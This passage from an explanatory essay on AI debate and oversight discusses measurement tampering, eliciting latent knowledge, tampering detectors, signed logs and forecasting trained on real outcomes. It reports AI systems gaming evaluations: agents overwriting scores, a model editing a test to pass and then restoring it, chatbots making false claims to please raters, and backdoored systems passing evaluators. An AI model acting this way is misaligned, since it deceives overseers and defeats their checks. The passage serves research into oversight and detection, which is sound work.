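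None of this shows that arguing improves the choice of experiments. If researchers test only the winners of a tournament, a high success rate might mean that the ranking is good or that most of the ideas were good. To find out which, they would also have to test some low-ranked or randomly chosen ideas. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) writes that each test in biology is slow, costly and only partly informative, and that evidence of AI systems going from hypothesis to experiment and back to a revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. She proposes that scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

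### The box that never runs out

An experiment can settle whether a particular drug kills particular cells, but some disputes depend on a general law. In an online discussion of debate, a critic imagined an inventor who convinces your boss that a box can produce electricity forever. Debating the inventor in front of your boss, you say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs in an appliance, the box powers it, and your boss is impressed.

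Rohin Shah, who had defended debate in the Fortnite discussion, replied that a debater could keep breaking down a claim until it became a prediction about an experiment, which the boss could then perform. The critic answered that no practical number of experiments would be enough. People use concepts such as potential energy and entropy to get from a few results to a law about every possible machine. Without these concepts, the boss would have to consider every type of machine separately, and the inventor could point to the sun as one that has never stopped.

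Shah agreed that the conclusion depends on such concepts but denied that the boss has to understand them. You could argue that energy is never created, that electricity is a form of energy, and that the box contains no infinite supply. If the inventor denies only the first claim, the debate moves to claims about how often physicists have tested that law and what they found. The boss would rule on one of those claims and might never learn what entropy is.

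That works if the boss can trust reports of past tests, which again raises the problems of documents and testimony. The critic also wanted to know what happens if the boss asks what energy is and cannot understand any answer. Shah did not expect the gap between debaters and judges to be that large, given unlimited time and explanation, and he wanted developers to keep it small. He accepted that debate could not scale indefinitely if there were concepts the judge could never grasp.

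He also proposed cross-examination, another way to supply the missing link. Someone asks a copy of the inventor, which has no memory of the debate, whether a machine can produce energy forever. If the copy has learned physics, it will answer no, and the boss learns that the inventor's case contradicts what the inventor believes. Shah argued that penalising such contradictions would favour honesty, because an honest debater can give the same answer in every context. The critic replied that training would then have two goals, winning and consistency, and that nobody had said how to count or weigh contradictions among many related arguments.

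That is a real gap in the proposal, although a direct contradiction about whether perpetual motion is possible would be easy to recognise. A more serious limit is that cross-examination can't catch an error both debaters share. Shah accepted this because he thought debate should aim for the best answer the AI's knowledge allows, which may not be the true one.

The boss could also avoid the general law, since the question is about one box. A 10-kilogram box full of lithium-ion batteries holds roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to light a 100-watt lamp for about a day. You could predict that such a lamp will go out within a month, and ask the inventor to predict that it won't. If it goes out, the inventor loses, and the boss can see that without knowing any physics. If the lamp stays lit, the boss has learned less, because the box might hide a radioactive source or a wire to the mains. The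 test also wouldn't work for a box built to last fifty years, or for any other claim whose results take too long to arrive.

### Whether an experiment is relevant

Someone also has to decide how much a result tells the judge about the original question. In the coffee debate, the question is about a term's learning, but Alice might propose a cheaper test in which students memorise a list of words. Suppose the judge thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the word test says anything about examinations. If it does, the 90 and 20 percent figures apply, and if it doesn't, a positive result is equally likely whether or not coffee improves learning, say 50 percent either way. After a positive result, the judge's probability should be

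(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / [(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5)] ≈ 67 percent.

A judge certain that the test is relevant would reach 82 percent, while one who thought it only 20 percent likely to be relevant would reach 57 percent. The two could agree on every detail of the experiment and differ only in how likely they think the test is to be relevant.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this judgement will remain with people even when AI systems do most of the research. Their example is a developer who wants to know whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Testing the system where it could do serious harm would be unsafe, so researchers experiment on substitutes, such as a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. Debaters can break the question into parts, but one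 part will be how relevant that experiment is to the new system, and a person has to judge that. If the person overrates the experiment's relevance, any safety assessment that relies on it may be wrong.

In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes. Physicists long accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon this idea. Bowkis and colleagues don't think developers can count on experiments to correct mistakes about scheming in time, because they might release a dangerous system before the mistake is corrected.

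Experiments that share an assumption, like articles that rely on one study, provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose ten experiments all favour safety. If their shared assumption is correct, each had a 90 percent chance of doing so if the system is safe and a 20 percent chance if it is not. But there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case all ten would favour safety either way. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is safe is then only about 81 percent, slightly less than after one favourable experiment that the judge knew to be sound. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine evidence with such hidden connections.

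They still think it is useful to break the question down if people can judge each piece correctly more easily than the whole. It is unknown whether this is true of relevance. The debaters can at least argue about relevance before the experiment, when neither knows which side the result will favour. Alice would then have to defend the word test as a measure of learning, and Bob would have to attack it even though its result might support him.

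## Protecting measurements from the parties they judge

Even a well-designed experiment is useless to the judge if a debater can change the result. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how much caffeine is in a cup of coffee from the campus café, and a laboratory offers to measure it. The measurement is a trusted channel only if neither debater can influence the instrument, the record of its readings or the choice of what to record. If Alice chooses which cups the laboratory tests, she can bias the result without touching the instrument by sending only strong ones.

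### From the cup to the judge

Suppose Bob is right that a normal cup contains 90 milligrams of caffeine, but Alice wants the judge to believe it contains 180. She could tamper with the measurement at several points between the café and the judge.

If the barista knows which cup the laboratory will test, Alice can persuade him to brew it twice as strong. The reading will be correct for that cup, but it won't describe what students usually drink. The laboratory's instrument compares the coffee with a reference solution of known strength. If someone has diluted that solution to half its labelled strength, the instrument will show 180 milligrams for a cup that contains 90. Once the laboratory has stored the reading, someone with access to the file can edit the number, delete it or replace it with an old reading from a stronger coffee.

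The judge will probably see a summary rather than the full file. If the laboratory tested ten cups, the summary may omit the weakest ones on the grounds that they were spoiled. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that a model's concise explanation may omit weak signals that a human analyst would have investigated, and that this risk is greatest when the process that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence. The judge may also read too much into a correct figure, for example by treating one cup from a Tuesday as typical of the whole term.

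An AI system that runs its own experiments may control nearly all of these stages. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, studied systems that repeatedly rewrite the software around a language model and keep the versions that score best. In their opening example, two lines in a large, mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the result is saved. They had an AI auditor examine published runs of five systems, and it flagged at least one suspect edit in 18 percent of rounds for one system and in 85 percent for another. In the two systems with the longest runs, some edits flagged in the first ten rounds remained in the final version, after 80 to 100 rounds.

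Those rates are rough because the auditor makes mistakes. In tests with planted edits, it found 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the innocent edits. If a round contained ten innocent edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would flag at least one of them 48 percent of the time. But the planted innocent edits closely resembled tampering, so the auditor may wrongly flag ordinary innocent edits less often. Wang and colleagues' definition of tampering also doesn't require intent to deceive.

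### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video they like, one that shows the diamond still on its pedestal.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a robber, while another lets him leave with the diamond but puts a fake in its place or shows the camera a false picture. If both produce the same video, they get the same approval. The system may therefore choose the second if that is easier than stopping the robber.

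The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but may fail against a sufficiently capable system. They also think it is dangerous to rely on adding ever more sensors to restrain an AI that is looking for ways to fool those sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a robber who puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The camera records him doing this if he is slow but records nothing unusual if he finishes between two frames, and doubling the frame rate would only force him to work twice as fast.

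The model that predicts the video may have the missing information. It presumably has to represent the tampering to predict that the camera will show a diamond after the robber has taken it. Christiano and colleagues would like to train the model to report the tampering, but they face the problem of inaccessible information, because the model might instead learn to report what a person watching the video would believe.

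They conclude that debate and amplification would not solve this in the worst case, even if both worked as intended, because explaining what the model had learned might take far more computation than training it did. Learning the prior, which Christiano had hoped would close this gap, might also fail, because the best background assumptions for predicting the video might contain nothing that people could recognise as a diamond. The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, then invited other solutions and received 197. It awarded 32 prizes, but for each of the main approaches it described a case where that approach would fail. It was looking for any case where a method could fail, so these cases aren't evidence of how often the methods would fail in practice.

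In a debate about the vault, Bob may know that the robber swapped the diamond for glass. He can say so, but Alice can deny it and play the video. Bob needs another observation that the judge can trust, such as a test of whether the stone scratches glass.

### Detecting tampering from inside a model

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault scenario into an experiment. They built four text datasets, one of which consists of short Python programs that each start with a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber take several actions, then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". All three indicate a diamond in both real and fake positives, but in a fake positive the diamond is gone. For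 example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness after the protector has changed the code that reports the shine and the description.

Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the measurements. The training data had 5,000 trusted examples, simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which were fake positives not labeled as fake. The task was to extract a score from the model that would separate real from fake positives. The researchers graded each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

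One of the best methods used failed tampering, as when a robber fools two measurements but not the third, so the measurements contradict each other. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise examples with contradictory measurements, hoping it would also detect tampering that fooled all three. The probe scored about 0.95 on the vault programs and about 0.86 on a set of stories in which an AI either earns a required profit or plans to deceive the auditor. It helped less on an artificial task about edited texts, and no method beat the simplest ones at telling correct computer code from code that only passed its tests. In those two datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence.

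In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the same probe and got 0.985 for the vault and 0.961 for the stories. They suspect small differences in the underlying model caused the increase and caution against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Their own method trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples but disagree on some of the untrusted ones. It came within about one percentage point of the probe on the vault without using any untrusted measurements, so it might help against a system that never leaves traces of a failed attempt.

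A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. When the researchers set it to raise a false alarm on 2 percent of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent.

Researchers have also looked for unusual activity inside a model. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes this as a way to tell whether a diamond is still in the vault or only appears to be. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on models they had trained to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when others did. Some detectors worked well, particularly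 on arithmetic, but none worked for every model and task.

The tests of these detectors have been fairly easy. Roger and colleagues did not train any system to evade theirs, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers have tested methods for extracting hidden knowledge on models that were not built to resist them. A debater that loses reward whenever a detector raises an alarm might learn to avoid the alarm while still tampering. For now, an alarm is a good reason to check a measurement, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the measurement is sound.

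### What an unreliable channel costs

In the coffee trial, a positive result had a probability of 0.9 if Alice's claim was true and 0.2 if it was false. Suppose the judge only hears about the result through a channel that reports the opposite 10 percent of the time, at random. The judge then hears of a positive result with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the claim is true, and

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is false.

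Starting from even odds, the judge should believe the claim with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.26) ≈ 76 percent after a reported positive, compared with 82 percent if the channel is perfect. After a reported negative, the probability is 20 percent instead of 11. For the university that stood to gain or lose $100,000, the value of the trial falls from $35,000 to

0.5 × 0.82 × $100,000 − 0.5 × 0.26 × $100,000 = $28,000.

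It should therefore pay up to $7,000 for a channel that makes no mistakes.

Suppose the channel errs only when Alice wants it to. She never changes a positive result, but she turns two in nine negative results into positives. At even odds, 45 percent of results are negative, so 10 percent of all reports are still wrong.

| Channel | Belief in Alice's claim after a reported positive | After a reported negative |
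|---|---|---|
| Always right | 82% | 11% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, at random | 76% | 20% |
| Wrong 10% of the time, always in Alice's favour | 71% | 11% |
| Alice can change every negative result | 50% | Never happens |

A judge who knows that only Alice could have interfered can fully trust a report that goes against her, but should discount one that favours her. Mistaking her tampering for random error would make the judge 76 percent confident in her claim, when the correct figure is 71 percent.

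Repeating a measurement corrects random errors but not deliberate ones. If the channel reports the same measurement three times with independent errors, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time, and a positive majority raises the judge's belief to 80 percent. But if Alice can falsify one report, she can probably falsify all three.

The average error rate may also be a poor guide to the cases that matter. Suppose a laboratory processes 1,000 samples, 100 of which would lose Alice a debate. If she falsifies only those 100, an audit of all the samples would show a 10 percent error rate, but the judge would learn nothing about any of her debates from a favourable report. Roger and colleagues see the same danger in tampering detectors, which would add little protection if they failed exactly when an AI system attempted something catastrophic.

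### Safeguards and the threats they leave

A second instrument helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. When two such instruments, each wrong 10 percent of the time, both report a positive result, the judge's belief returns to 81 percent. An attacker also has to make both instruments give the same false reading. If a robber hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict. However, a convincing fake diamond will look real on any number of cameras, and an attacker who controls the computer that stores all their footage can alter all of it. The second instrument should therefore measure something different, such as hardness, and send its readings to a different computer.

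Digital signatures protect recorded measurements from undetected changes. A signature is a code calculated from the record with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the record. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) kept a signed log of everything an AI coding agent did, outside the agent's reach. In a demonstration, a scripted agent sent out a secret password, then deleted the evidence from its own transcript. A simple program standing in for the judge found nothing wrong with the altered transcript, but the signed log still contained the deleted actions. When Ghosh removed them from that log too, the signature check failed. An unsigned copy outside the agent's reach revealed the same actions, so the signature helped only to detect later changes to the log.

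Ghosh also tested a real model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the same environment. It never touched its transcript in 40 runs, but it apparently never noticed the opportunity, and the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. In three runs of a related experiment, the model changed a test to make it pass, ran it, and then restored the original. The final files looked normal, and only the log of each action showed the change.

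Anyone who has the key can sign a false record, and Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders must trust his statement that the keys stayed secure. Someone can also replay an old reading with a valid signature. *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a system for sensing with wireless signals, ties each reading to a time window, and it rejected every replay in a simulated attack. But a signature can't establish that the original reading was correct. If the barista brewed a special cup for the laboratory, signing the result doesn't make it less misleading. A signature also doesn't prevent errors in summarizing the records. Ghosh's scoring program at first counted some failed tests as passes, although the signed log was accurate.

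Calibration on known cases can catch a faulty instrument. If the laboratory tests cups with a measured amount of caffeine added, the diluted reference solution will show up immediately. This doesn't work if the instrument or its operator can recognise a test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests and pollute far more on the road. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) reports a similar result for AI. A tampered system made the same decisions as the original on ordinary tests, so every evaluator that looked only at its outputs accepted it. But when a trigger word appeared in a request, the tampered system followed a hidden malicious instruction.

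The known samples should therefore look like the disputed ones and be mixed in with them without warning. Bob could choose when to send the known samples, since he gains by exposing an instrument that favours Alice. He must not know which samples are disputed, or he could tamper with them. If both debaters would benefit from the same false reading, someone else has to choose when to send the known samples.

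## Rewarding claims only when the outcome is known

Developers can use delayed verification for claims about the future, such as whether a passport will arrive before a flight, because even a perfectly secure instrument can't measure something that hasn't happened yet. They record the claim and the probability each debater gives it, then calculate the reward when they learn the outcome.

The record has to state in advance what will count as true, who will decide and on what date. "The passport will come quickly" is too vague to score, so the forecast should be something like "the passport will be at this address by noon on June 3". The developers also need to keep the debate so that they can later reward the statements that led to a good forecast.

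### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability forecasts that is highest on average when forecasters report what they believe. The most common one uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. A lower score is better, so developers use its negative as the reward.

Suppose Alice says there is a 90 percent chance that the passport will arrive in time and Bob says 40 percent. If it arrives, Alice loses (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Bob loses 0.36. If it doesn't, Alice loses 0.81 and Bob loses 0.16.

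Now suppose Alice really believes the chance is 70 percent. If she reports p, she expects to lose

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

Reporting 70 percent therefore gives her the lowest average penalty, 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 if she reports 90 percent and to 0.30 if she claims certainty. A forecast of 50 percent receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so a debater who knows anything useful does better on average by reporting her actual estimate than by claiming ignorance.

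To keep the debaters' rewards summing to zero, developers can collect both forecasts in secret and give each debater a reward equal to the opponent's loss minus its own. If the passport arrives, Alice gets 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35 and Bob gets −0.35. Alice can't change Bob's loss, so she still does best by reporting the probability she believes. Declaring the closer forecast the winner would remove this incentive, because against Bob's 40 percent Alice would do just as well by saying 100 percent as by saying 70.

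The logarithmic score, another proper rule, rewards the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance, the logarithmic loss is 4.6, and at 0.1 percent it is 6.9. The Brier loss rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that honest forecasts are optimal under all such rules, but different rules can teach a model different things when training is limited.

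### The cost of waiting

Developers may need feedback within weeks, and many important claims take years to resolve. Suppose resolution times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. The share that resolves within three months is

1 − e^(−3/24) ≈ 12 percent.

Half of the claims are still unresolved after nearly 17 months, and a tenth after more than four and a half years. By then, the developers will probably have replaced the model that made the claims.

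The early 12 percent may also differ from the rest. Consider claims that a journal will withdraw a certain paper within two years. Such a claim can be confirmed at any time but refuted only after the two years are over. If journals withdraw a tenth of the papers at a steady rate over the two years, 1.25 percent of the claims will have resolved after three months, all of them true. A model trained on those alone would learn to predict withdrawal with near certainty. To avoid this, developers should score claims with the same deadline together, after it has passed.

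Some researchers shorten the wait by choosing questions that resolve quickly. Each evening, the system that Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe takes up to 500 questions about the next day from 72 websites, such as what the highest temperature in Dallas will be. A model searches the web and gives a probability four separate times for each question. The system stores these attempts, looks up the outcomes the following evening, adds the negative Brier scores and updates the model. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events it calls 70 percent likely happen.)

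But over five days, the system discarded an average of 36 percent of the questions because it could not retrieve their answers on time. Han and colleagues recognise that this wastes useful feedback. It could also bias the training if postponed events differ from those that happen on schedule.

### Training on real outcomes

Most researchers avoid the wait by using events that happened after the model's training data ends, so the researchers know the outcomes but the model doesn't. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. They rewarded its forecast with the negative Brier score. The model saw the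 questions in chronological order and each one only once, because repeating them would have taught it the answers instead of how to forecast.

The researchers later added about 100,000 questions written by software. They tested the trained model on 1,265 newer questions, combining seven forecasts for each. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for o1, a much larger model from OpenAI. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the bettors were still clearly better. In a simulation, the trained model made $52 by betting $433 against those prices, but the untrained model also made a profit.

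The standard training method can make a model overconfident even when the reward favors accurate probabilities. It compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the model answers 0 percent once and 10 percent once. Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the 0 percent forecast scores 0.01 higher. When the event does happen, the 10 percent forecast scores 0.19 higher, so it is better on average. But dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so training favors the 0 percent forecast because it wins more often. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39 percent of forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent with the division, compared with 8 percent without it. A debate that rewards only the closer forecast has the same fault, because it also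 ignores how much closer that forecast was.

Training has since worked with fewer questions and other models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score and 5,120 questions to train a 32-billion-parameter model. A separate model with access to later news, but not to the forecasts, determined the outcomes. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the trained model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times as large scored 0.211.

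Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model from OpenAI on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where answering 50 percent to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models at the time. Without background research and special forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points. The scale can mislead, because answering 18.8 percent to every question, the share of similar questions that had come true in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3. Mantic also found that the Brier reward made training more stable than the logarithmic one did.

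Most of this work uses yes-or-no questions, which a model can often get right for the wrong reasons. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They had software write about 52,000 of these questions from news articles and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give an answer and the probability that it was right. When they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4 percent. Debaters might likewise say they don't know too often if a correct but uncertain answer brings almost no reward.

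More recent systems learn to search as well as to forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains such a system with the negative Brier score and proves that any policy that maximizes the training reward is also the best possible forecaster, but not that training will find such a policy. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it choose its own searches. On 265 other questions, its Brier score was 0.254, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. But answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.250, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The training improved the model's calibration considerably, but this test is weak evidence that the model can find useful facts by itself.

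The best complete forecasting systems do far better. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so the choice of bots matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

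These results make delayed verification practical for claims that resolve within months. A debater trained this way might forecast the outcome of a drug trial about as well as a human expert, but a tournament of short-term questions can't show how well it would forecast something twenty years away.

### Simulating hindsight

Developers could also show a judge what would probably happen instead of waiting for it to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. When simulated customers rated a chatbot immediately after a conversation, it learned to please them with false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. Their ratings rose while their purchases got worse.

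In the other version, the customer gave the rating only after a language model had simulated the outcome of the purchase. The researchers tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored a purchase that failed the buyer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. People averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. Regret fell from 64 to 23 percent. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, so those ratings did not reflect the difference in outcomes.

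The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated television by praising it. The simulation could use a list of each product's true features, which the customer hadn't seen. No such list exists if Alice and Bob disagree about whether coffee improves examination marks, so a simulated term at college would only reflect the simulator's assumptions. Liang and colleagues prove that a simulator need not be accurate to remove the chatbot's incentive to distort its advice, but an inaccurate one can still train the chatbot to give bad advice without that incentive.

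### Knowledge leaked from the future

Testing a forecaster on past events is called back-testing. It saves years of waiting, but it measures foresight only if the forecaster knows nothing about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a forecaster can get information about the outcome.

The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given that question in a 2025 back-test can infer that the answer is no, because the testers must already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had resolved early in a way that allowed this kind of deduction. Questions written from later news also give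 away answers. For example, if a question asks whether police will find a body in a trash can on a certain street in Detroit, it was almost certainly written because they found one.

Searches can also reveal later events, even with a date limit. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what has become important since. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 brought up the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic.

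A model's training data may extend past the date its developers state. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data. When the researchers told the model that its knowledge ended in November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The date may have been a guess based on earlier reports, but a tester can't easily rule out that the training data covered the meeting. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work, because the model can't reliably identify when it learned something.

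A small leak does more damage than it might seem to. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast h and the outcome y, with weight w on the outcome. The forecast's distance from the outcome shrinks by the factor 1 − w, so its Brier loss becomes

(1 − w)² × (h − y)².

Suppose an honest model would give a 40 percent chance to an event that then happens, for a loss of 0.36. If half the signal leaks (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 70 percent and the loss falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Leaks reduce the loss most for surprising events, where an honest forecaster would have done worst.

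Many researchers look for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. None of the models could have known the answers, but the check still flagged four of them, because a model forecasts better when its knowledge is fresh. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate freshness from leakage, so a tester needs something else, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers. Another way is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy where the training data ends, since stale knowledge lowers accuracy only gradually.

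Leaks can harm training as well as tests. More than 40 percent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer in their text. Training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. In a debate, if Alice knew the outcome from a leak, she would be rewarded for whatever argument she gave for it, and a judge trained on such debates might learn to trust bad arguments. Leaks could also harm learning the prior, Christiano's search for useful background assumptions, because it too starts from past forecasts.

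Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed pages with late dates and had another model inspect the rest. Using only open questions is safer. The system in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains on bets still unresolved when it collects the forecasts, together with new questions that resolve three to seven days later. This prevents leaks, but training must again wait for outcomes and is limited to claims that resolve soon.

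### What outcomes cannot teach

People see only the outcome of the plan they choose, so they cannot score predictions about the plans they reject. Suppose Alice thinks free coffee has a 60 percent chance of raising marks and extra tutoring has an 80 percent chance, but she wants the university to choose coffee. She can report 60 percent for coffee and 10 percent for tutoring. If the university believes her, it will never try tutoring, so nobody can score her lie about tutoring.

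The university could remove the incentive by choosing tutoring at random 5 percent of the time, whatever the debaters say, and multiplying the score for tutoring by 20 when it does. Alice's lie would add 0.7² = 0.49 to her loss, before the multiplication, each time tutoring went ahead, so it would add 0.05 × 20 × 0.49 = 0.49 on average, the same as if the university always tried tutoring. In some cases the debaters could ask for an experiment instead. Neither is acceptable when the rejected plan might kill someone.

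Some outcomes become known too late to be useful. If Alice says that a new AI system is safe to release and it then causes a disaster, the developers will know that she was wrong, but lowering her reward won't undo the harm. If the system has taken control of the computers that calculate rewards, the developers may not even be able to lower her reward. Claims about irreversible harm need to be checked before anyone acts on them.

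Rare lies are also likely to go undetected. If one claim in 10,000 is a deliberate lie and developers score 1,000 claims at random, they have a 90 percent chance of scoring no lies. Even if they score one, they may not notice. A Brier loss can't exceed 1, so one lie in 10,000 claims raises the average loss by at most 0.0001. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average loss ran from 0.178 to 0.203, a range more than a hundred times as large as that increase. A debater that can tell which claims will never resolve could also lie only in those claims.

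Many scored claims can also depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 that thinks the two parties are equally likely to win the next American presidential election. If it picks a winner and makes all its other political forecasts consistent with that choice, it has a 50% chance of beating every honest forecaster. Under a proper scoring rule, this gamble lowers its average score, but developers who test many models and keep the one with the highest score may still choose one that gambled and happened to be right. They should group claims that depend on the same event and count each group as a single test.

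### When the outcome comes too late or never

If nobody will learn the outcome in time, developers can at least check whether a debater's forecasts are consistent. Suppose Alice gives a 70 percent chance that a treaty will survive until 2040 and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance that it won't. A trader could sell her two bets for a total of $1.20, one paying $1 if the treaty survives and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, and would have to pay out only $1. At least one of her forecasts must be wrong, and developers can tell this without waiting until 2040.

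Training on short questions may improve consistency on long ones. Chandak and colleagues asked their model about events up to 2028 and found 44 percent fewer inconsistencies by a measure based on bets like these, and 19 percent fewer by a statistical measure. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same model, gives smaller overall improvements of 15 and 4 percent, with consistency between a claim and its opposite getting worse by 46 and 37 percent.

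A good set of forecasts must be consistent, but Alice could answer every question as if she were describing a slightly different world, and her answers would be consistent but wrong. So researchers have looked for ways to reward accuracy when nobody can observe the truth, by comparing each person's answer with other people's.

In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the typical forecast of another skilled group. If they expect that group to be accurate and can't communicate with it, their best strategy is to forecast as accurately as they can. When the researchers tested this on questions whose outcomes they could check later, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of people rewarded for matching the actual outcomes.

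In Bayesian truth serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. They are rewarded for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 percent of a company's engineers say that a product has a hidden fault, and on average the engineers predicted 15 percent. For their answers, those who said yes each score log(0.30/0.15) ≈ 0.69, while those who said no score log(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.19. Yes scores higher, even though it is the minority answer, because it is more common than predicted. An engineer who has seen the fault has more reason than others to think that colleagues have seen it too, and so expects to gain by saying yes. The argument requires many people who start from similar assumptions but have different information, a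 condition that a hundred copies of one model don't meet because they all have the same information.

### How everyone can agree on a falsehood

A self-resolving prediction market is closer to a debate, because the participants see and improve on one another's forecasts. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen described the idea in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Alice gives a probability that the claim is true.
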